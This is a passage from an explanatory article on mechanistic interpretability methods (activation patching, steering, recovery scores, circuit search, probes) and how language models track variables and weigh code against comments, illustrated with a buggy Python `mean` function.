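If the model accepts either clue, a researcher who only replaces clues one at a time in the faulty run will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Such redundancy exists in GPT-2, an older language model, where some attention heads take over when researchers disable others that do the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that this backup makes up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, disabling a head that normally adds 2 to the logit margin would lower the margin by only 0.6.

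Copying a late component's output can be sufficient to restore the diagnosis even if earlier components computed it and the late one only passed on their results. In the extreme case, copying the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer always reproduces the source run's next token, so it gives no evidence about the algorithm. Path patching, a finer version of this test, lets the copied activation reach only one chosen component. It can show whether a head affects the answer directly or through a particular MLP.

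The result also depends on how a researcher makes the comparison prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) either replaced the key words with similar ones, such as another landmark, or added random noise to the key words' vectors. When Zhang and Nanda added noise, MLPs around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL appeared especially important for recalling facts, but this peak was much weaker when they replaced words. They recommend replacing words, partly because they found tentative evidence that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. For `mean`, this favours changing the 1 in the loop's header to a 2 over adding noise to its vector.

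Establishing a circuit takes more than one intervention. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, requires four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples. This standard seems reasonable for a debugging answer too, though it is demanding.

### What steering adds

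To steer a model, a researcher typically averages its activations over one kind of prompt, subtracts the average over another kind, and adds the difference to the activations in a new run, often after multiplying it by a constant. If the output changes, the added direction can change the model's answer, but the model may never use that direction without the intervention.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) began with a case where the model uses the state they edited. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter code model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal representation of this bit without changing the written text. If later steps use this representation, the model should apply the next move to the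 altered state.

The model did so on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. Changing the next move changed the prediction to match, so the edit had not simply inserted an answer. A similar test for `mean` would alter the model's representation of `total` partway through the loop and check whether the model adds the next element to the altered value.

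Ordinary steering, by contrast, relied on unusually large vectors. Shih and colleagues tested it on converting verbs to the past tense with a Qwen model and on translating English into Spanish with a Llama model. They shuffled the worked examples in each prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, then used a steering vector to restore the right answer. The vectors had 54% and 82%, respectively, of the effect of copying in the activations from an unshuffled prompt at every remaining layer. But at the layer where the researchers added them, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical difference between the shuffled and unshuffled runs. When scaled down to the size of that difference, they had less than 2% of the effect.

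In Qwen, a vector of the same size built for a different task worked at least as well as the intended one. The study covers only one task and one layer per model, and the researchers picked settings where steering was strong, but it shows that successful steering needn't recreate anything the model does on its own. A vector could make the model write "first" about `mean` without the model detecting that the loop starts too late. The same caution applies to steering with features for code correctness.

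Failed steering is also hard to interpret. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied maths solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the remaining arithmetic correctly. In all five models they tested fully, the preference for the written sign usually peaked in the last quarter of the network. They then subtracted a direction for the sign from the residual stream. In Llama-3.3-70B, this flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in one type of calculus problem, but in Phi-4 it flipped almost none, even though the preference for the sign peaked just as late in the network.

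In Phi-4, about 15 layers redundantly write the sign, and the output favors it by a much larger margin, which probably explains the difference. So a researcher may have found the right place even if steering there fails to change a diagnosis. A practical way to predict where steering will work is to try a weak intervention first. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) reports that such a trial predicted the effect of stronger interventions far better than evidence about where the model represents the information did.

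### The recovery score

Patching usually moves an answer part of the way, so researchers need to measure how far it moved. Suppose a researcher asks the model how many elements the loop in `mean` skips at the start of the list. Here the logit margin is the score for "one" minus the score for "two". The source prompt contains the original loop and the user's report of 3.33. The destination prompt contains a loop that starts at index 2 and a report of 2.00, which is what that loop returns for [2, 4, 6].

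The recovery score is

```
recovery = (patched margin − destination margin)
           / (source margin − destination margin)
```

If the margin is 3 in the source run and −2 in the destination run, and copying one state into the destination run raises its margin from −2 to 1, then

```
recovery = (1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3/5 = 0.6
```

A score of 0 means the copied state did not change the margin, and a score of 1 means the destination run now has the source run's margin. The score is negative if the copied state pushes the answer away from the source, and above 1 if it pushes the margin past the source run's margin.

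A recovery of 0.6 doesn't mean the state holds 60% of the information, because several states may carry the same information and copying any one of them could give a similar score. You also can't tell from the score alone whether the answer changed. In this example, the model starts to prefer "one" when the margin passes 0, which happens at a recovery of 0.4.

The margin can also move because the intervention damages the model. Suppose the copied state fits its new context so poorly that the model scores the two words equally. The margin then rises from −2 to 0, a recovery of 0.4, even though the copy transferred no useful information. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the scores of the individual tokens. If the score for "two" has fallen sharply and the score for "one" has hardly changed, damage is a likely explanation.

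Recovery can also be misleading when the source and destination margins are close, because their difference is the denominator. Suppose the margins are 2.02 and 2.00, and copying an irrelevant state shifts the margin by 0.05. The recovery is 0.05/0.02, or 250%. With margins of 3 and −2, the same shift gives 0.05/5, or 1%. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) warns of this problem and instead reports how often the patched model still ranks the right candidate above the wrong one. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) plots the change in logits directly for a control in which the margins were almost identical.

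Computing a score for each prompt and then averaging the scores makes the problem worse. In the two cases above, suppose the useful state gives 3/5 = 0.6 on one prompt and the irrelevant shift gives 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 on the other. The average is 1.55, which suggests more than a full recovery. Shih and colleagues instead divide the average change by the average reference change, which gives 3.05/5.02, or about 0.61, here. The nearly useless prompt then barely affects the result. Dropping prompts with small denominators would also work if the researcher sets the cut-off before seeing the results.

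### Crossing the code with the report

The two prompts in the last example differ in both the code and the user's report. A state that recovers 0.6 of the margin could therefore carry information about where the loop starts or about the number the user reported. The model's answers don't resolve this ambiguity, because it would output "one" for the original prompt and "two" for the altered one whether it relied on the code or the report.

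Two more prompts make it possible to tell these sources apart. Pairing each loop with each report gives four prompts in total, and in each one the model has to complete the sentence "The number of elements the loop skips at the start of the list is".

| | User reports 3.33 | User reports 2.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Loop starts at 1 | Code and report both give "one" | Code gives "one", report gives "two" |
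| Loop starts at 2 | Code gives "two", report gives "one" | Code and report both give "two" |

The words "at the start of the list" are necessary because a report of 2.00 could otherwise point to the first two elements or to the last element alone, since both add up to 6. The changed parts should also have the same number of tokens, so that positions line up across runs. The report therefore uses 2.00 instead of 2, though the researcher would still need to check how the particular model splits the numbers. Abdelsalam and colleagues matched tokens in a similar way in their study of code that conflicts with comments and names.

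The mismatched prompts show which source the answer follows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the margin for "one" over "two" comes out as follows:

| | User reports 3.33 | User reports 2.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Loop starts at 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Loop starts at 2 | −1 | −2 |

The model's answer follows the code in both mismatched cells. Changing the loop's start from 2 to 1 raises the margin by 4 with either report, and changing the report from 2.00 to 3.33 raises it by 1 with either loop. The report has some influence, but not enough to decide the answer. If the answer followed the report, the margins in the mismatched cells would have the opposite signs.

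Testing only one mismatched cell could be misleading. A model might say "one" in both mismatched cells because loops that start one place too late are more common than loops that start two places too late. A researcher who looked only at the cell where the code gives "one" would wrongly conclude that the model follows the code.

The researcher can then use the same four prompts to search inside the model. To look for information about the code, the researcher copies states between the two runs with a report of 2.00. Only the loop's start differs between these runs, so any recovery must come from that difference. Their margins are 2 and −2, which makes the denominator of the recovery score 4. To look for information about the report, the researcher copies states between the two runs with a loop that starts at 1. Their margins are 3 and 2, so the denominator is only 1, and random shifts in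 the margin distort the recovery score four times as much.

Agarwal and colleagues used a crossed comparison of this kind in their study of signs. They sorted solutions by whether the sign was right and by whether the model had written plus or minus, and found two late layers in Qwen-2.5-72B that always push towards minus, even when the model correctly writes plus. If they had looked only at wrong minus signs, those layers would have seemed to be the source of the mistakes.

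The crossed test can't distinguish simulation from pattern matching, because both start from the code, so a researcher would still need swaps such as moving the loop's total between runs. The model also has to finish a prepared sentence, so it can't reply that the report doesn't match the code, which may be the best answer in the mismatched cells. The researcher should therefore collect free replies as well. Four prompts about one list are too few, so the researcher should also repeat the test with other lists, names and loops.

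### When a behaviour looks localised

When changing some of a model's components changes its answer, the conclusion that the behaviour is located in those components can depend heavily on the set-up. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) show this in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*. They asked whether a small group of components is responsible for code models' tendency to write Python when the prompt names no language.

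The experiments covered 55 settings, drawn from ten open models and three alternative languages (Rust, C# and PHP). The score for each prompt was the total probability of next tokens that typically open code in the alternative language, such as `fn` in Rust, minus the total probability of tokens that open Python code, such as `def`. The preference was the score for a prompt labelled with the alternative language minus the score for one labelled Python, so it can be at most 2.

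To find a circuit, the researchers replaced the output of each attention head and MLP with its average, ranked the components by how far the score for the alternative language fell, and kept the top 12 or 40. They then copied these components' activations from the run on the alternative language into the run on Python, and looked for a smaller set that produced at least 90% of the effect.

They then compared each circuit with 30 random sets containing the same number of components. Without this control, an effect might mean only that copying that many activations tends to change the output. They also corrected for the number of tests using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the circuits that pass. Without a correction, 15 tests of circuits with no real effect would produce 0.75 false positives on average at the usual 5% threshold.

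On the five base models, which had no instruction tuning, a circuit passed in 1 of 15 settings (CodeLlama-7B with Rust) when the search could keep 12 components, and in 6 of 15, including that one, when it could keep 40. A researcher who tried only 12 components would probably have reported that the preference isn't localised, but trying only 40 could have led them to report that it sometimes is.

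A circuit can pass the test and still have little effect. Four of the six circuits found with 40 components shifted the score by less than 0.07, compared with a preference of about 1.6. The largest shift was 1.25, for PHP in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Copying the circuit's activations made the model favour the other language on a Python prompt in only 2 of the 45 settings with labelled prompts. Steering changed the most likely next token to the other language's syntax in 9 of them, but often at strengths that damaged the text. In one case, strong steering towards C# also put C# code into unrelated replies.

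The choice of prompts mattered even more. The labelled prompts end exactly where the model has to choose a language. When the researchers used ordinary code from an existing collection instead, the measured preference fell from about 1.6 to about 0.01 and no circuit passed. This drop doesn't show that the models had lost their preference, because the ordinary samples end wherever the matched programs happen to end, and the model is rarely about to write a word such as `def` or `fn` there. With simple instructions that named no language, the models still leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 cases, though much more weakly than with the labelled prompts.

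A claim that a behaviour is localised is incomplete without the number of components the search could keep, the prompts the researchers used, and how much of the effect the circuit explains. Kumar and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of component limits. They tried only two, so their results show that the limit matters but not at what limit the number of circuits would level off.

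The crossed test for `mean` has a similar weakness, because its prepared sentence forces the model to choose between "one" and "two" at a particular position. A circuit found with this test might contribute little when the model describes the bug in its own words.

### Blamed neurons and repair neurons

Correcting a model's mistake by changing some neurons doesn't necessarily show that those neurons caused it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found a problem with this kind of inference. They used a form of activation patching to estimate which layers of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, stored each of 652 facts, then edited various layers to change those facts.

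The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the estimates of where each fact was stored raised this to only 94.8%. Later work suggests that the link between where a fact is located and where editing works best varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of locating facts in two models, and the methods agreed closely in both. But the layers they identified were the best ones to edit in only one of the models.

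In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the question for individual neurons in code models. They corrected models' calls to outdated versions of software libraries. For example, a library removes the `loop` parameter from its `wait_for` function, but a model trained on older code still includes it. Their method, ASTRA, changes the model's weights so that it writes calls that match the current version.

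ASTRA starts from a description of the new interface and a correct solution. It runs the model over the solution with four wordings of the description, and counts a token as failing if its logit is less than 5 above its strongest competitor's. To choose which MLP neurons to change, ASTRA scores each one by how strongly it currently pushes the model towards or away from the correct token. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. ASTRA calculates new vectors for the chosen neurons that should correct all the failing tokens together.

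The central calculation is an approximation for how the correct token's lead responds to a change in the neurons' output vectors:

```
change in lead = Σ_j k_j (c · δw_j) / s
```

Here k_j is the activation of neuron j, δw_j is the change to its output vector, c is the direction that separates the correct token from its competitor, and s is a normalisation factor. The change also affects later layers, so ASTRA reruns the model and repeats the calculation for up to ten rounds.

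An edit can correct a model's token without changing the neuron to blame for the error, as an invented example shows. Suppose s is 1 and the correct token needs its lead to rise by 6. Neuron A has an activation of 1 and its output vector has a component of −4 along c, so it lowers the lead by 4. Neuron B has an activation of 3 but its output vector has no component along c, so it doesn't affect the lead, and A is the one to blame. Correcting the token through A alone requires changing its output vector by 6 along c. Through B alone, a change of 2 is enough, because 3 × 2 = 6. Changing A by 3 and B by 1 also works.

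To measure this gap, Gu and colleagues calculated a correction for each mistake, allowing every neuron in the selected layers to change. They treated the neurons that contributed most to this correction as the best repair neurons and compared them with an equal number of the most-blamed neurons. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one set. If two sets of 100 neurons share 30, their Jaccard index is 30/170, or about 0.18.

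The overlap averaged between 0.15 and 0.20 for every combination of model and programming language, and did not exceed 0.29 in any of 1,332 cases. Sets chosen at random would overlap by about 0.02, so blame carries some information about where a correction could go. But the best repair neurons come from the researchers' calculation, and another way of calculating the correction might select different neurons.

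ASTRA changes the neurons judged most responsible for a wrong answer. Gu and colleagues tested it on 622 Python tasks and 708 Rust tasks with three open models. They told the corrected model nothing about the new interface and measured Pass@1, the share of tasks on which its answer passed all the tests. ASTRA averaged 66.7%, compared with 48.4% for STAR, the best rival method, and 20.1% for the unrepaired models. Side effects on unrelated code were small for the two larger models and more noticeable for the smallest.

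These results show that changing the blamed neurons can correct the mistake, but not that those neurons caused it. Gu and colleagues point out that many sets of neurons can meet the same requirements. In one of the three models, two other ways of ranking neurons produced repairs that were not significantly better or worse. In another, the ranking method greatly affected the repairs, so some neurons are clearly better places to make a correction than others.

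The form of the corrections is another reason not to read them as a diagnosis. They mostly made the neurons write in a new direction and did little to strengthen or weaken their existing output. The original mistake might lie much earlier, for instance in an attention head that fails to attend to the relevant part of the prompt, and changing a late neuron could compensate for it. If a model wrongly output that the loop in `mean` skips the last element, changing a few late neurons might replace "last" with "first" without correcting whatever went wrong when the model processed the loop.

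## How models keep track of variables and of what code does when run

A model that simulates the faulty `mean` on [2, 4, 6] needs the intermediate values that Python computes:

| Point in the run | `i` | Element added | `total` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | | | 0 |
| After the first pass | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| After the second pass | 2 | 6 | 10 |

The model has to bind `xs`, a name in the function's definition, to the list of numbers in the user's call. It also has to work out that `range(1, len(xs))` produces 1 and 2, find the elements at those positions, and add each one to `total`. A language model has to keep values in the residual stream and fetch them with attention heads, because it has no store like Python's, which keeps each value under its variable's name and overwrites it when the value changes.

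The loop makes this harder because the line `total += xs[i]` runs twice but appears in the prompt only once. The model processes that line in a fixed number of layers, so it must either compute both passes within them or finish the sum at a later token. Researchers understand binding in small models fairly well but know much less about loops.

### Following a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied programs that contain only 16 assignments and a query for one variable's value. Each assignment sets a variable to a digit or to another variable. Finding the queried value takes one to four hops, where a hop is one step along a chain of assignments. The programs also contain irrelevant assignments, some of which branch off the relevant chain.

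They trained a 12-layer model with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 of these programs and no other text. In the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% as it learned to answer with the digit on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often works because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. Much later in training, accuracy rose above 99%, wherever the answer was in the program. Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same three phases.

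To find out how the trained model does this, Wu and colleagues used activation patching. The source run had a different digit at the start of the chain, and they looked for activations that made the model answer with that digit. One of their programs contains this chain, shown here without the irrelevant lines:

```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The value starts at the token `8`. In the first hop, head 6.5 (head 5 in layer 6), with some contribution from head 7.7, copies it to the `b` on the right of `q = b`. In the second hop, the value moves to the `q` on the right of `z = q`, and in the third it moves to the `z` in the query. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 are responsible for most of this movement in the second and third hops. Finally, three heads in layer 11 copy the value to the colon, where the model writes its answer. Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third hops, which suggests the model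 uses a similar lookup each time.

A head also has to find the right line to copy from. Wu and colleagues examined the token on the right of each assignment and found 10 directions in the residual stream that encode the digit and 26 that encode the name of the variable on the left. The position of the `8` therefore holds both the value 8 and the name `b`, so a head at a later `b` can find that position by matching the name. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%. This is good evidence that the model uses both the digit and the name. However, Wu and colleagues did not break the attention scores into features, so the name matching is inferred from the swaps.

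The trained model still uses its early shortcut. When the answer is on the first line and the chain has several hops, the model moves the digit straight to the colon in layer 1, bypassing the chain. Accuracy fell sharply on programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17 when the answer was on the first line. When the answer was further down, the model stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 hops, though it had trained on at most four. Its test score, above 99.9%, did not reveal that it was using two methods. In four-hop programs, the interventions could follow the value only as far as the second line of the chain, so the account of the general method is incomplete.

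Probes alone would have been misleading. Wu and colleagues trained probes to read the values of all 26 possible variables at the end of each line. In the best layer, the probes got only 31% of assigned variables right and recovered the program's complete state 9% of the time. The interventions succeeded because they targeted different tokens and less information. The model processes each line before it reaches the query that names a variable, so each line probably stores its own variable's value and no position stores a full table. For `mean`, the model could still store `total` elsewhere even if a probe failed to find it at the end of a line.

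### Python circuits small enough to read

The model in that study was trained entirely on programs that only resemble Python. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used more realistic code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained models on Python written by other language models, and forced most of the weights to be zero to make the circuits easier to read.

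After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of activations to be nonzero at each point. As a result, each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, which are the individual numbers in the residual stream.

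They tested the models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to write a colon after `while True` but a new line after `return True`. In a third, it has to write `.add` after the name of a variable that holds a set, but `+=` if the variable holds a string.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do it with every other node fixed at its average value. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or one component's reading from or writing to a residual channel. They usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%. At the same loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted Python equally well.

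This search tests whether a circuit is sufficient, since only its nodes respond to the prompt. To test whether it is necessary, Gao and colleagues fixed the circuit's nodes at their averages and left the rest of the model intact. Performance on the tasks then dropped severely.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its algorithm looks like this, with the activations simplified to whole numbers:

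```
for each earlier token:
    detector = 1 if the token is (" or (' , otherwise 0
    kind     = +1 for (" , −1 for (' , otherwise 0

at the last token:
    attend to the token whose detector is 1
    copy its kind
    if kind is positive, raise the score of ")
    if kind is negative, raise the score of ')
```

The first MLP computes `detector` and `kind` with one neuron each. An attention head in layer 10 uses `detector` to decide where to attend and copies `kind` from that token. When the model reaches the end of `print("hello`, the head attends to the `("` and copies its `kind` value, +1, so the model closes the string with `")`. This circuit explains both what the head copies and why it attends to that token, which most attribution graphs can't do. The researchers are confident that it describes how the model closes strings in their task.

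The circuit that tracks a variable's type is closer to what `mean` requires, but Gao and colleagues only partly explained it. Suppose the program begins with `current = set()`. A head in layer 4 copies the name `current` to the `set()` token. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name to find the `set()` token and copies the type from it. This resembles the mechanism in the assignment chains, where the position of a value also carries the name of its variable. Two differently trained models arrived at similar solutions, which is some evidence that larger models use one too. But Gao and colleagues inferred this algorithm from inspecting the circuit, and the circuit's parts do not separate cleanly into one concept each.

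A third circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a bracket signal over all the earlier tokens and compares the average with a threshold, which can look like counting open brackets. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one gives 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list is 40 tokens long, the average is only 0.05, and the model closes it with one bracket instead of two.

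The numbers here are invented, but Gao and colleagues found that long lists cause this mistake, even in dense models of similar ability. They also caused the opposite mistake in the sparse model by putting unmatched brackets in a comment. A language model might track `total` with a similar estimate that works on short lists and drifts on long ones. Its answers on [2, 4, 6] wouldn't show whether it was using such an estimate.

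These were the only three circuits they interpreted by hand, and they chose them because they looked simple. For the other tasks, they have small circuits but no step-by-step explanation. A circuit can also pass the tests for sufficiency and necessity even if some of its nodes don't mean what their labels suggest. A stricter test requires any two activations that supposedly mean the same thing to be interchangeable. The circuits passed it on some tasks but not all.

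Their choice to ablate with averages instead of patching activations matters especially for variables. In the set-or-string task, the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so copying activations between them can't reveal the part of the circuit that handles the name. The averages come from many different programs, so replacing that part's activations with them removes the name, and the model fails the task.

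*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights in one of these models and found that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models. It also points out that a single weight can play different roles in different circuits, so an explanation of its role in closing strings might not hold in other circuits.

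### Whether pretrained code models run the loop

None of the sparse circuits that Gao and colleagues explained executes a loop. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) came closer in *From Brewing into Resolution*, where they gave short Python programs to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an existing code model with 28 layers. Each prompt ends with an unfinished comment that the model has to complete with the value of a variable, which is always a single digit.

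For each layer, they trained a probe to read the correct answer from the activation at the last token of the prompt. They also copied that activation into a run on a prompt that contained only the final comment, without the code, and let the remaining layers finish. If the model then gave the correct digit, the activation held the answer in a form that those layers could use.

The answer usually became readable well before it became usable. When both happened, the average gap was 10.7 layers, more than a third of the model's depth. The test for usability is strict, though, because later layers in the original run can still attend to the code. An activation that fails in the shortened prompt may therefore already be useful in the full one.

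To study loops, Chen and colleagues compared programs like this one with versions that write out each update as a separate line:

```python
x, y = 3, 4
for k in range(4):
    x, y = y, x + 1
```

Here the pair (`x`, `y`) starts at (3, 4) and becomes (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), so `x` ends up as 5. The unrolled version repeats the line `x, y = y, x + 1` four times. The model did worse on this version, although a model that executed code line by line should do at least as well on it, because each update has its own tokens where the model could store the result. The probe could read the answer at about the same depth in both versions, but in the unrolled one the answer more often failed to become usable.

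They traced part of this difference to the MLPs in layers 25 and 26. For programs that update two variables, they copied the outputs of these MLPs from the loop run into the matching unrolled run. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct answer's logit and corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying an MLP output from a random program closed 29.5% of the gap and corrected no answers, so some of the effect was not specific to the matching program. Copying the attention output from layer 26 closed 10.9% of the gap and also corrected no answers.

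This intervention shows that late MLPs help turn the result into an answer, but it doesn't show how the model computed the result. The loop above has a shortcut. When the number of passes is even, the final `x` is its starting value plus half the number of passes, so a model can calculate 3 + 2 = 5 without representing (4, 4) or (4, 5). Chen and colleagues looked for the final answer but not the intermediate pairs, so their results fit both the shortcut and step-by-step execution. A shortcut like this might also explain why the loop was easier than the unrolled version, because the loop states the number of passes and the model would otherwise have to count them, but they did not test this.

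Other parts of `mean` may cause trouble too. The model reached a usable answer and kept it in 61.1% of programs with one nested function call, but in only 2.5% of programs with three. In most of the added failures, the model never reached a usable answer. With longer arithmetic, it more often reached one and then lost it in later layers. Restoring the earlier activation corrected an average of 47.8% of the cases across all tasks where the model had lost a usable answer. The model had evidently worked out the right value in many of those programs before giving a wrong final answer.

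All of these programs were written for the experiment. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) instead used standard solutions to programming exercises, and ran them to record the final value of each variable. They trained probes on four code models to read this value, focusing on cases where the model gave the wrong one. In three of the models, the probes' accuracy was roughly 28% to 37%, well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten possible values.

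But the right value often appears in the prompt. Guessing among the values in the prompt would be right about 31% of the time, and no model's probe was clearly better than that. In `mean`, a probe that gives 4 as the total after the first pass might only be detecting the second element of the list. The final total of 10 is a better target because it appears in neither the code nor the user's report.

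Ravulapalli and Chadha also steered the models towards the value that the probe had read. In the clearest case, this corrected 49% of the wrong answers, but steering towards a wrong value also corrected 33%. In a separate puzzle about objects moving between boxes, probes read the original contents with 54% to 87% accuracy and the current contents with at most 29%.

They got a better result on simpler Python programs in which the model has to follow one variable. Probes on six models often recovered the right value when the model's own answer was wrong. But the probes never beat the model's own output scores, which often ranked the right value second, so the information the probes found was still present in the output scores. These results need independent confirmation, because the researchers acknowledge that some of the paper's data and code are not public.

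Some researchers doubt that models simulate programs at all. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, argues that models reconstruct a program's state from familiar patterns in code and that this fails when the code looks unusual. The loop results fit that view, but the assignment-chain results are evidence against it as a general claim. The model in that study learned a shortcut from its training data, but it also learned a procedure that worked on much longer chains. It is more useful to ask which method a model uses on a particular program, and the experiments have not answered that for loops.

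### From small models to an assistant

The findings on variable binding are the most likely to carry over to an assistant. According to Wu and colleagues, Davies and colleagues (2023) traced variable binding in LLaMA-13B, a general language model, to nine attention heads and one MLP. Feng and Steinhardt (2024) found that sufficiently large models in two families mark related items with matching labels, and that these labels still work when researchers move them between tasks. Assistants are made by training such models further, and Prakash and colleagues (2024) found that this kind of training strengthened an existing circuit for tracking entities without replacing it.

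Ravulapalli and Chadha saw a similar improvement in how OLMo-2-7B, an open model, recalls pairs of names and tasks among distracting text. Fine-tuning on example responses reduced its mistakes from 194 to 58 in 400 trials. These studies make it plausible that an assistant reading `mean` connects `xs` with [2, 4, 6] by labelling and lookup. They don't establish that the assistant uses the same layers or number of steps as the small model, and the pairs in the OLMo test were not code.

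To connect their sparse circuits directly to dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one and learned maps between the two sets of activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense one, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to the colon signal had a weaker effect. The dense model was tiny, and extending the method to large ones would take a lot of compute, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability.

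The evidence on loops lacks a test that changes an intermediate value, such as changing `total` from 4 to 5 after the first pass to see whether the final total becomes 11. None of these studies ran such a test on a loop that a pretrained model had to work through without writing out the steps. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes a technique that could help find where to intervene. The technique copies all the activations up to a chosen token at one layer, which shows how far along the text the relevant information has moved by that layer. The researchers used it on sequences of permutations, where each step rearranges a set of items. The same approach could show whether a model finishes the sum while reading the loop or only when it reaches the question.

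Real programs make such a test harder. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out that code can branch on information the model never sees, such as a random number or another program's reply, and that models may skip loops and approximate their results, which leaves them uncertain about the state afterwards. Printing intermediate values in the training examples made tracking easier to learn. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) extends this by training models on records of running programs to predict the next state after a command such as "step into". This is evidence about what models can output after special training, but not about how an ordinary assistant reads a loop.

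An assistant can also avoid the problem by writing the steps down. *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that most mistakes occurred when a model gave only the final result without a full trace of the program. If the reply includes "after the first pass, `total` is 4", the value has its own token, and attention heads can copy it when the model works out the second pass. The loop then becomes a series of short additions. A researcher could change the written 4 to 5 and see whether the model continues with 11. If it did, that would show that the model calculates from the trace, at least once the trace is there.

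## How the model weighs code against comments, tests and bug reports

A model could simulate `mean` perfectly and still not find a bug. On [2, 4, 6] the function returns 3.33, which is correct if the programmer wanted to skip the first element in the sum but still divide by the length of the whole list. The loop is wrong only because the programmer intended something else. That intention can't be inferred from Python's rules alone, so the model has to infer it from the function's name, comments, tests and the user's report, and then compare it with what the code does.

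Comments help a model fix a bug only if they describe what the code was meant to do, independently of what the faulty code does. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that comments generally help models fix bugs. But when the researchers generated the comments from the buggy code, every model did the same or slightly worse. Such a comment on `mean` might be "adds up the elements from index 1 onwards", which presents the bug as the intended behaviour.

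The wording of a bug report may also affect whether a model fixes the bug. *How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?* (Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues, 2026) describes two bugs in matplotlib, a Python plotting library, that affect the same function and need the same fix. GPT-4o-mini fixed only the bug whose report names the error and includes a reproducible example and a workaround. The other report describes the problem less directly. The two replies alone aren't enough to tell whether this difference caused the failure.

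### When a comment contradicts the code

Abdelsalam and colleagues tested what happens when the code and the text around it disagree. They use "cue" for text that suggests what a program does but has no effect when it runs, such as a comment or a function name. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python functions. The following is a reconstruction of one of their examples:

```python
# Returns True if the number is even.
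def compute(n):
    return n % 2 == 0

print(compute(4))
```

The expression `n % 2` gives the remainder after dividing by 2, so the function returns `True` for even numbers. The other two versions each change one word or number:

| Version | Comment | Code | Actual output | Output the comment suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | even | `== 0` | True | True |
| Cue changed | odd | `== 0` | True | False |
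| Code changed | even | `== 1` | False | True |

The old and new text take up the same number of tokens in all four models: CodeLlama-7B-Python and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the first task, each model had to predict the program's output.

| Model | Correct, aligned | Correct, cue changed | Correct, code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
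| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points when the cue and the code conflicted. Many of the wrong answers were the ones the cue suggested, and these made up to 49% of all answers in one condition. The results are easiest to interpret when the cue was changed, because the code and the correct answer stayed the same, so the new cue must have caused the drop. When the code was changed, the new version might also have been less familiar and so harder to predict.

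The drop probably overstates how often comments mislead models. The researchers kept a pair of functions only if at least one of the four models answered the aligned version correctly and followed the misleading cue in the other. A random sample of functions with wrong comments would presumably include many that mislead none of the four models.

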